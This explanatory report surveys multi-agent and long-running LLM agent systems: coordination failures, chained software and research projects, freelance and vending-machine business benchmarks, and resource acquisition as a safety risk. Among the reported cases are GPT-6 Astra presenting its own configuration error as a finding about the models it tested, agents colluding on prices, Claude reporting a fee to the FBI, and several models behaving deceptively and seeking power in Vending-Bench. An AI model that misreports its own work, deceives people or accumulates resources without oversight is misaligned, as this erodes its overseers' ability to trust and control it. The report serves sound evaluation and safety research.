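In 2025 Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of seven popular multi-agent systems into 14 types. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which cites more than 200 recorded runs, 42% of the failures came from poorly specified tasks or roles, 37% from problems between agents, and 21% from inadequate checking. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) puts the dataset at more than 1,600 runs and quotes the conclusion that better models alone would not fix all of these failures, because the way the agents are organised can also be at fault.

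Newer models are better at combining the work of many agents. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build an online fantasy game in a shared code repository. Groups of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 sets of changes, respectively, but few entered the main version because they conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, largely because they avoided one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged their work. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, so the improvement came from the models. Even so, every group's game was bad.

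Separate files don't guarantee that the parts will work together. One payroll agent may store a missing start date as an empty field while another stores it as 1 January 1900, and each will pass its own tests. An organiser can prevent this by setting shared rules before work starts. In the Vals AI test, Opus's lead agent usually wrote these rules before any building started, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. Its teams were slower than a single agent partly because the other agents had to wait for the rules.

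Duplicated work is easier to fix, but it can take up much of a team's effort. Anthropic's early research system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. A shared record of who is doing what reduces duplication. In another Anthropic experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, with a forum for discussion and an arbiter to confirm their findings. Using Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, and some agents built tools or specialised in one kind of flaw. Independent agents, each told where to look, found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. About half of the group's flaws were outside the directories assigned to the independent agents. Inside those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so running both was better than running either for longer.

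### Copies that make the same mistakes

Unlike people on a team, who bring different experience, copies of one model differ only in what their contexts contain, and they often make the same choice even when the options are open-ended. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at once and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents across several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

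Shared blind spots reduce the value of both repeated attempts and separate checking. Suppose an agent's work contains a serious error 10% of the time, and a reviewer catches 90% of errors. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the agent's, 1% of the work ends up wrong. Now suppose half of the errors come from a blind spot the reviewer shares, so it misses all of those and still catches 90% of the rest. The share of wrong work rises to 5.5%, and two more reviewers from the same model would lower it only to about 5%.

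Agents that make identical choices can also cause failures that no single agent would cause. When Anthropic had agents share a system with limited capacity for jobs, they all started programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, these programs made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

The puzzle experiments by Pushkin and Abbé suggested that different models may have different blind spots, but mixing models doesn't reliably improve results. In a small test by Kim and colleagues, mixed teams under an organiser scored 12.6 points lower than teams of only the stronger model, and mixed teams of equals gained just 2 points. A different model seems more promising as a reviewer than as a weaker colleague, though the test didn't compare the two roles. Different information can also help. In *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026), the developer Clement Pang reports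 that reviewers who never saw the discussion behind a piece of code regularly notice an option its author missed.

### The case for one agent with the full context

Pang's experience runs against the well-known argument in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, published in June 2025 by Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. In Yan's example, a clone of the game Flappy Bird, one subagent draws a background in the style of Super Mario, another makes a bird that doesn't match it, and the organiser has to combine the two misunderstandings. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with Yan, describes this as a "game of telephone" in which critical information disappears. According to the summary in *Cognition / Devin*, agents should see the full record of earlier work rather than a message about it, because every action contains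 decisions that a short message leaves out. Yan therefore advised keeping one agent with one continuous context.

Later experiments support the point about lost information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision to make, such as whom to hire. The facts given to all four favoured the wrong option, while the facts favouring the right one were each given to only one agent. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found that when several people share a budget or a codebase, one agent serving all of them did better than a separate agent for each, in all four settings tested.

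Anthropic's research system was the obvious counterexample to Yan's argument in 2025. Searching is mostly reading, and two agents that read different pages can't break each other's work. Yan partly revised the argument ten months after the original article, writing on Cognition's website that a narrower class of team now works, in which several agents contribute ideas but changes are made in only one line of work. ZenML's *Multi agent systems in production code generation and review at scale* (2026) lists the forms this takes, including a separate reviewer and a small model that consults a larger one on hard questions. By Cognition's own count, the reviewer finds two bugs per set of changes, and 58% of them are severe.

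Cognition's products go beyond that rule. Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes a main agent that divides a large task among other agents, which change code at the same time, each on its own virtual machine. The main agent then resolves conflicts and combines the results. Other companies still prefer one agent. At the software company Sentry, according to Wroblewski's notes, an agent with a single set of instructions and no assigned roles contributes more code changes than anyone else.

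Better models may make the choice less important. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would train models to work in teams instead of relying on elaborate prompts. The difference between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 in the game experiment is at least consistent with that prediction.

Yan's objection also applies to a single agent once the project no longer fits in one context window, because the agent's notes leave out decisions just as messages between agents do. An agent that has converted fifty payroll files over five episodes may have no more information about the first ten than an agent that never worked on them.

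## What chained systems have completed and where they have failed

Chains of agents have done work that would take people months, even though they lose information between episodes. Most of the large successes are in software and mathematics, where a program can check the result. Agents do much worse on work that a person has to judge, such as choosing what to study or interpreting the results of an experiment.

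### Software with tests

Several well-known projects produced new versions of existing kinds of software. In January 2026 Cursor described coding projects that ran for weeks, including one to build a web browser. In February Anthropic presented a compiler for the programming language C, built by Claude agents working in parallel. A compiler translates code into instructions a processor can carry out. Redwood Research describes Claude's work on this compiler as almost entirely autonomous.

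A compiler suits agents because it is easy to check. An agent can compile the same program with the new compiler and an established one, run both results and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ, the new compiler is almost certainly wrong, and the agent can shorten the program until it finds the line that causes the difference. A browser is harder to check. An agent can compare how the new browser and an existing one display a web page, but that reveals little about speed or security.

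In Epoch AI's benchmark MirrorCode, an agent has to recreate an existing program. Greenblatt found that agents were especially good at replacing existing programs with improved versions, such as faster or more secure ones. More recent models have recreated whole programs that took people years to write. In one week, they also rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in the programming language Rust.

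In trials published in April 2026, Greenblatt wrote an orchestrator and gave it several very large jobs. Two were software projects that would take 3 to 30 person-years, and the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One program matched or nearly matched a fairly complex commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some of the features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free program of its type. The code quality was low. Greenblatt ran the projects several times with different prompts and settings, and the results were surprisingly similar.

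The human contribution was small but important. Greenblatt spent one or two hours writing guidance on what to pursue, how to measure progress and which infrastructure to use, and could reuse much of it for other jobs. During the runs, Greenblatt had to remind the agents which measures mattered most and tell them to clean up their code, although the instructions already included this. The agents also tended to treat the work as finished before trying any serious improvements.

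Greenblatt expects that a person could help the agents a lot with 15 minutes of tips a day, because many of their mistakes are obvious even to someone who barely knows the project. Over two weeks, the tips would take three and a half hours, a tiny share of the labour, but they would give the agents the sense of the bigger picture that Cotra and Newman think is hard to write down.

These trials don't establish a time horizon of 3 to 12 months. METR counts a task as a success only if the agent completes it, while Greenblatt's agents did part of a much larger job and left faults in their work. Outsiders also can't check the amounts of work, which are one person's estimates for two projects that Greenblatt chose not to identify.

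The same setup achieved much less on an AI research task that involved improving something people had already optimised well. Greenblatt estimates that the agents made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. Results were easy to check here too. The agents' main difficulty was finding good ideas, choosing among them and deciding how long to spend on each. They spent most of their time on small adjustments, and a lot of it waiting for experiments to finish.

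On small safety research projects, the agents could do straightforward parts that would take a person a day to a few weeks. Opus 4.5 at first skipped large parts of its assignments, but Greenblatt reduced this with better prompts and a better scaffold. Poor judgment then became the main obstacle. Agents made somewhat bad choices or considered a result good when it wasn't. Greenblatt often compensated by having them do the project far more thoroughly than a person would, which produced a lot of low-value work.

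### A proof and a search through DNA

Chained systems have also produced research results. In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the advantage of quantum computers. The conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

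People had supplied a precise question, and the answer could be checked very strictly. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof. Human experts have also gone through the proof and understood it.

Lean gives less guidance during the work than a set of software tests. When a program passes 600 of 1,000 tests, an agent can see its progress and choose a failing test to work on next. Lean can confirm each lemma, but not whether the lemmas are leading towards the theorem, so the system needed a way to find promising ideas and stay with them. Greenblatt's April estimates covered only tasks that don't require new ideas, and agents have since gone beyond such tasks in mathematics.

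In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, or more than two years of continuous work for a single agent. A search like this is easy to divide among agents, but it is harder to determine how important the discovery is. In early October researchers still didn't know what the enzyme system does.

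*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) describes a dispute that followed the discovery. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times in September that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't access them.

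If the agents independently found something that specialists had also found, the result is less novel but still strong evidence of what the agents can do. If people told them where to look, the evidence is weaker, because choosing where to look may have been the hardest part of the project.

### Why tests lengthen the horizon

Greenblatt attributes the software results mainly to tests that an agent can write and run cheaply. The agent keeps using these tests to improve its program, so few mistakes ruin the project, and work can continue as long as someone pays for it.

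An agent that has misunderstood the task may write tests that confirm its misunderstanding. Greenblatt suggests having different agents write separate sets of tests, or having an agent improve the tests during the project. Even good tests help only if the program can improve in small steps and each failure gives some indication of what to fix.

Under the earlier formula for a chain with a verifier, feasible project length depends heavily on the quality of the checks. With the 12-hour horizon that Cotra reported for Opus 4.6, checks that catch 95% of bad pieces would allow projects of 240 hours (six work weeks), and checks that catch 99% would allow 1,200 hours (about seven months).

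Greenblatt estimated that the public models available on 1 March 2026 had a 50% horizon of between one month and several years on easily checked software tasks, given a good scaffold and a total budget similar to what a person would cost. Greenblatt had previously expected horizons on such tasks to be only about four times as long as on METR's, but now considered a ratio well above 100 plausible. A month of work is 14 times Cotra's figure of 12 hours, and three years of work is 500 times.

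Greenblatt also forecast that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on these tasks would reach years to decades, while the 90% horizon would be much shorter, probably hours or days. That gap is far wider than a constant failure rate would produce, since a one-year horizon at 50% success would then imply a horizon of nearly two months at 90%. A 90% horizon of days would mean that tasks of the same length differ enormously in how hard they are for agents, so that agents complete some year-long projects and fail at some week-long ones. The commenter who proposed the decomposed time horizon would describe the completed year-long projects as work that a series of people could do, each working for a few days.

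Greenblatt thinks METR's figures are lower mostly because its tasks are harder to check and harder to improve in small steps. Greenblatt also thinks better scaffolds would help moderately on these tasks, and estimates that scaffolds matter more once a task would fill at least a third of the model's context window.

### Work that people have to judge

In one of the judgment tasks in METR's November 2026 update, models design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers score the designs. In another, models score philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

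The same article reports clear progress on designing evaluations. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year ago "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the statement that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can reach the bar without METR wanting to use it. Faisal is more negative, writing that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects that trends on work like this will remain difficult to establish.

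METR had seen similar problems in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve (METR, 2026). But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In September, METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results (METR, 2026). METR still thought full automation of AI research and development was unlikely, but it was uncertain about this.

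Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that required picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one.

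GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment. It set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Such a mistake could do a lot of damage in a chain, because later episodes might plan further experiments around the false finding, and every file and program they inherited would appear to work.

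*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, two of them new. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

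An average of 82% can still mean that nearly every piece of work needs repair. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. With a 65% chance, it would meet them all about 1% of the time. The selection of tasks is also biased against the models. Epoch removed a basic charting task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch continues to remove tasks this way, the remaining ones will always be those that models fail.

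OpenAI's data on its own research show that agents' success varies widely by type of work. In September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. In November, the company reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

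A success rate of 46% on such tasks implies a 50% horizon of roughly three hours, about 13 times shorter than the work week that Faisal reports for METR's suite. In April, Greenblatt estimated that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and he didn't think the gap was growing rapidly. These ratios come from different tasks and models, so they are only a rough sign that the gap has widened. Naam also concludes that it has widened, because OpenAI's figures at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than projected from METR's chart.

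The poor result on inference code also shows that agents can't do some software work well. Some code is hard because a change in one place affects many others, or because a realistic test requires expensive computers. Greenblatt's example is optimising a full-scale training run. An agent can easily change the code, but finding out whether the change made the run faster without making the model worse requires a costly experiment.

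### Feedback, judgment and training

Agents may do badly on such work because they get too little feedback while doing it. A comparison by Greenblatt supports this explanation. Some tasks are easy for a developer to score but hard for an agent to check while it works, for example because the developer has a hidden answer. Developers can train models on these tasks just as they can on tasks with open tests, so if training were the main cause of the difference, agents should do about equally well on both.

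Greenblatt's impression is that agents do much better when they can check the work themselves. Performance seems to drop much more between those tasks and tasks that only the developer can easily score than between the latter and tasks that nobody can easily score. This impression comes from using the models, not from measurement, but it suggests that agents benefit a great deal from feedback during the work, beyond what the same feedback contributes to their training.

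Yet some agents had feedback and failed anyway. The results of Greenblatt's AI research task took little effort to check, but the agents still made only days of progress, perhaps partly because people had already found the easy improvements. GPT-6 Astra's failure is harder to excuse. The model had data showing that 22% of its runs had returned nothing, a clear warning sign, but misinterpreted it. More tests would not have helped unless one of them checked for that particular mistake.

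Weak judgment explains these cases better. It also explains why agents write poor code even when the specification is complete, since tests check what a program does but not whether the next person to work on it will understand its structure. Weak judgment also affects checking when there are no tests and a model reviews the work instead. A model that prefers its own output to better work by people will approve much that it should reject. It could catch so little of the bad work that the chain's horizon would be hardly longer than that of one episode.

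The third explanation, training, helps account for the weak judgment. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores. This works best when a program can score each attempt, as in coding and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures sped up around when reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

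Greenblatt thinks good judgment comes mostly from reinforcement learning in the relevant field, or from *pretraining*, the earlier stage where a model learns to predict text. Judgment learned in one field doesn't seem to carry over well to others, and Greenblatt estimates that pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. On this view, models should have good judgment in fields with plenty of checkable training tasks and poor judgment elsewhere. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof fits that prediction, because finding it took a sense of which ideas were promising, in a field where models have trained on a great many checkable tasks.

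The three explanations are compatible. Feedback seems to matter most for how long an agent can continue without going wrong, because it lets the agent recover from mistakes. Training seems to matter most for which fields the agent has good judgment in. If that is right, better tests would let agents work longer on the kinds of projects they can already do, but would help much less with research in which the agent has to decide what to test.

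It is less clear how long the weakness in judgment will last. The best model's average score in Epoch's trials rose from 65% to 82% between October and November, though the two rounds may not be exactly comparable. Judging only whether a result is usable can also hide progress. One researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, released over about three years, to reproduce an experiment from an AI safety paper, and scored each attempt against 14 requirements. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly with GPT-5 because almost every earlier attempt had failed as a whole.

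The same test suggests that developers may be able to train models on more kinds of work as the models improve. The earliest attempts were so poor that the 14 requirements could hardly have distinguished between them, so a developer would have had nothing to reward. Once models began getting parts of the experiment right, the list became a useful score. However, the test covered a single coding task with three attempts per model, and requirements are much easier to list for a known experiment than for a new research idea.

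For now, many projects contain both kinds of work. Greenblatt expects agents to be very useful in AI research for writing efficient versions of exactly specified experiments and for building internal tools. But most of the research either needs expensive experiments to check or takes judgment to plan and interpret. By Amdahl's law, this remaining work limits how much agents can speed up the research overall.

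## Building up money and other resources through many small tasks

An agent that can't direct a research project may still be able to do small paid jobs and save the proceeds. If a later episode finds $7,000 in an account, it can spend the money without knowing which jobs earned it, even if earlier episodes left no notes. This differs from a handoff, in which the next episode has to understand unfinished work before it can continue.

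Failures also do less damage in separate jobs than in a chain of dependent steps. If an agent with a 40% success rate attempts a hundred separate jobs, it gets paid for about forty. It can also turn down the kinds of job it does badly, whereas an agent working through a chain has to complete every step.

An agent can use money and prepaid computing time without memory, but it needs memory to maintain customer relationships. If one episode promises a regular customer a delivery on Friday, later episodes need to know about it. Stock and reputation fall in between. A storeroom of drinks keeps its value when the scaffold clears the context, but an agent that doesn't know what it paid for the drinks may sell them at a loss. A good rating attracts new clients even if a freelancing agent remembers none of the work that earned it, though the rating will fall if later work is worse.

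### When small jobs make a profit

Suppose a job pays V, an attempt costs c to run, and a failure causes a further loss L, such as a refund or wasted materials. If the agent succeeds with probability p, its average gain per job is

$$pV - c - (1-p)L$$

If a job pays $50 on success, costs $10 to run and loses another $5 on failure, an agent that succeeds 40% of the time gains an average of $7 per job, while one that succeeds 20% of the time loses $4. Over a thousand jobs, the first agent gains about $7,000 and the second loses about $4,000. If the jobs succeed or fail independently, chance makes little difference over that many jobs, and the first agent will usually gain between $5,300 and $8,700.

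Whether an agent makes a profit on the average job therefore matters more than its time horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon can build up money from one-hour jobs if it makes a small average profit on them, while an agent with a 40-hour horizon that loses money on every job gets poorer, and does so sooner if it works faster. A longer horizon helps if it raises the success rate or opens up better-paid work, but lower costs can help just as much. At 20% success, cutting the running cost from $10 to $5 turns the $4 loss into a $1 gain without any improvement in the agent's abilities.

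The cost of failure can matter even more, as the table shows for the same pay and running cost.

| Loss on failure | Gain at 20% success | At 40% | At 80% | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | −$4 | $7 | $29 | 27% |
| $50 | −$40 | −$20 | $20 | 60% |
| $200 | −$160 | −$110 | −$10 | 84% |

An agent with a low average success rate can also make a profit by accepting only the kinds of job it does well. Suppose it succeeds at 20% of jobs because it always completes one kind and always fails at the rest. If it can recognise the first kind and accepts only those jobs, it gains $40 on each.

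### Success rates on freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best source for real prices and success rates. It is a benchmark built from 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, including product designs, floor plans, animations and data analyses. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, though the median cost was $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good.

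In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The six or so it completed were worth $1,720 in total, or about $287 each, out of a possible $143,991. Many of the agents' failures were basic, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one.

The rate has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% in July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* put Fable 5.2 at 41.3% in November, compared with 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The rise since 2025 comes from the test setup as well as better models. In the July tests, each agent had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work until it was satisfied or the budget ran out.

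These rates don't yet establish that the work is profitable. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If every attempt cost that much, a successful project would have to pay $949 on average to cover the failed attempts as well. At Fable 5.2's success rate and the same cost, it would have to pay $363, which is well below the average price in the index but above the median. Actual costs may be lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the limit high enough for most projects to finish without reaching it.

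People also did part of a freelancer's work. They found the projects, supplied complete briefs and judged the results. The index leaves out jobs that need contact with a client or a team. A real business would have to pay for finding customers and settling disputes, and its customers may be stricter than the evaluators. Fable 5.2 fell short of the employee standard in Hong's tests on Epoch AI's own work.

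An agent could raise its margin by submitting only good work, but it would have to be able to tell which work is good. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and assessed them as a client would. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25%, so at most about a third of what the judge approved was acceptable. One GPT-5.5 submission included an attractive AI-generated picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed.

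In the index, success rates did not fall as the human completion time rose. Agents still could not do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. A time horizon is therefore a poor guide to what an agent can earn from freelance work this varied.

### Simulated vending machines

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether an agent can keep a business going, which separate projects don't test. The benchmark, from the founders of the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, simulates a vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email, sets prices and has the machine restocked. No people take part, so a language model writes the suppliers' replies, a formula determines how many customers buy at each price,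 and a second agent restocks the machine.

Each step is easy, but a run can last 2,000 messages and 25 million tokens. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens, but it can store notes outside that window. Each model had five runs, each scored by final cash plus the value of unsold goods.

| | Average final worth | Worst run | Average day when sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
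| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| One person, one attempt | $844 | $844 | Sold until the end (day 67) |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

The best model beat the person on average, but every model had runs that collapsed. The collapse usually began with a small mistake, when the agent tried to restock on the morning of a supplier's confirmed delivery date, before the goods had arrived. A person would have checked again later. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead decided that the business had failed, announced its closure and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. An o3-mini agent typed out the names of its tools instead of using them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.

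A full memory doesn't explain these breakdowns well. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its 30,000-token memory filled up, and across nine models there was almost no correlation (0.17) between when memory filled up and when sales stopped. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. Nine averages are not much evidence, but the records of the runs also suggest a different cause. The agents formed a false belief about the business and then treated everything that followed as confirming it. This differs from goal drift because most of them were still trying to save the business.

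Sonnet's worst run also shows that an agent can become confused and still keep most of its money. The agent lost only $24 and still had $476. In a fresh episode, the agent might have noticed the money and the delivered goods and started selling, because the story about the FBI wouldn't have been in its context. Backlund and Petersson didn't test such resets, but one Gemini 2.0 Flash agent recovered by itself after hundreds of messages, when it reread an old email and noticed the date.

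A later version, Vending-Bench 2, simulates a full year and, according to Epoch AI, adds hostile suppliers and delayed deliveries. Its runs last about 2,000 turns, while the other benchmarks Andon Labs compared in a talk at AI Engineer (2026) had 175 or fewer. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year. In a competitive version with several machines on one street, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance at $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because competitors take customers from one another. Agents now often get through the whole year, and they are increasingly held back by the quality of their business decisions.

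Newer benchmarks extend the idea to online shops and supermarkets. *AutoVend* (2026) examines how an agent's performance changes with the size of the operation as well as over time, which matters because whoever runs a business that accumulates money will usually want to expand it.

### Shops with real customers

In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the goods, set the prices and dealt with customers over a messaging service. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler.

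The shop lost money. When an employee offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink, which cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It also bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Claudius also had a poor memory. After a customer pointed out that nearly everyone who received the employee discount was an employee, it announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

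Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to New York and London. Many of the changes gave Claudius the memory it needed to manage stock and customers. Software tracked its customers and orders, and its inventory always showed what each item had cost. Claudius also had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic considers such procedures among the most effective changes and compares them to institutional memory.

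People still had to approve purchases, deliver goods and get Claudius out of trouble. It agreed to fix the price of a future onion purchase, then backed out when someone mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. It also tried to hire a security guard for less than the minimum wage.

Andon Labs' seven real machines had sold more than $14,000 worth of goods by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). That is about $2,000 per machine, before costs.

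Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna interviewed and hired staff, but made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. Early press reports put the shop's revenue at only $2,000. Even at $20 an hour, its two full-time workers would cost $1,600 a week. Backlund said that Luna could do each necessary task individually, but that making a profit might take something more strategic.

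Willison (2026) recounts that the agent running a café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. The staff put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". In both businesses, people do the physical work. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs itself employs the San Francisco staff and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends only on an AI's judgment.

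### Why the balance doesn't grow in a straight line

A thousand jobs at a $7 profit make $7,000 only if there are a thousand customers. An office buys a limited number of drinks, and a second vending machine in the same corridor mostly takes sales from the first. In other markets, more supply lowers the price. If pay falls from $50 to $30 in the earlier example, an agent with a 40% success rate loses $1 per job. Agents can cause this drop in pay, because anyone can start more copies as soon as a kind of work becomes profitable.

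A growing business also attracts attention from banks, tax authorities and customers, which matters most if it earns money in ways that others would object to. In the competitive simulation, the agents began to coordinate prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. A real business that fixed prices with its competitors could face prosecution, so the simulated profits may include money that a real business couldn't keep.

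A single mistake can also wipe out the balance. Suppose each job brings in $7 on average but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything saved so far. The agent has only a 37% chance of completing a thousand jobs without such a loss. Once the balance reaches $7,000, the risk costs an average of $7 per job, which cancels the profit, so the expected balance levels off there however many jobs the agent does.

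Something similar happened when Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a shop in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters tried to get free goods from it. Futurism reports that the agent started with $1,000 and went broke after buying things that included a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. A business owner can reduce this risk by limiting what an agent may spend without approval, which is one reason the human checks in Project Vend mattered.

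Running many shops at once spreads the risk only if they fail for different reasons. If each of a hundred shops has an independent 1% chance of ruin in a given month, the owner will lose one that month on average. But if they all run on the same model, a customer who finds an argument that gets free goods from one shop can use it in the other ninety-nine. Anthropic warned of this after the first phase, and the second phase provided an example. The shopkeeper, Claudius, got a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, whose job included stopping unwise generosity. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic attributes the manager's blind spots to its being the same model as the shopkeeper.

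### Testing for resource acquisition as a danger

Backlund and Petersson also intended Vending-Bench as a safety test, because an AI would need capital in many hypothetical disaster scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench instead tests individual abilities an AI would need to copy itself and keep running without human help, including the ability to obtain money and computing power. Separate tests show which steps an agent can't do, but passing them all wouldn't prove that it could support itself, since Luna could do each part of running a shop without making the shop profitable.

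The business experiments show that agents can find suppliers, sell goods and hire people. They provide less evidence about whether an agent could do this without an owner, because companies supplied Luna's starting money and lease, employed its staff and handled legal matters. Anthropic describes a nearer-term danger that criminals could use such agents to fund their activities, and adds that more capable AIs may later have their own reasons to acquire resources without oversight.

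Andon Labs monitors its real vending machines for deception and power-seeking as well as business skill. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview behaved deceptively and sought power in the simulation. Opus 4.8 behaved better, but Fable 5 moved back towards the earlier models' conduct and found justifications for what it did.

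## Keeping the same goal and plan across episodes

An agent that has saved money could still spend it in a later episode on something its owner never wanted. A long project also needs what Chen and colleagues call *coherence*, meaning the agent's actions stay consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan for reaching it. For the agent to stay coherent, each episode needs four things from the ones before it.

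| What must survive | What can carry it | What its loss looks like in the payroll project |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the project | Notes, logs and the project's own files | An agent forgets that the old database stores some dates as text |
| The plan | A task list or design document | An agent shuts down the old database while some reports still depend on it |
| The standard of acceptable work | Tests, written criteria, a reviewer, a fixed instruction | An agent marks a file as finished that earlier episodes would have rejected |
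| The goal | An instruction that every episode reads | An agent starts tidying up the old program instead of moving it to the new database |

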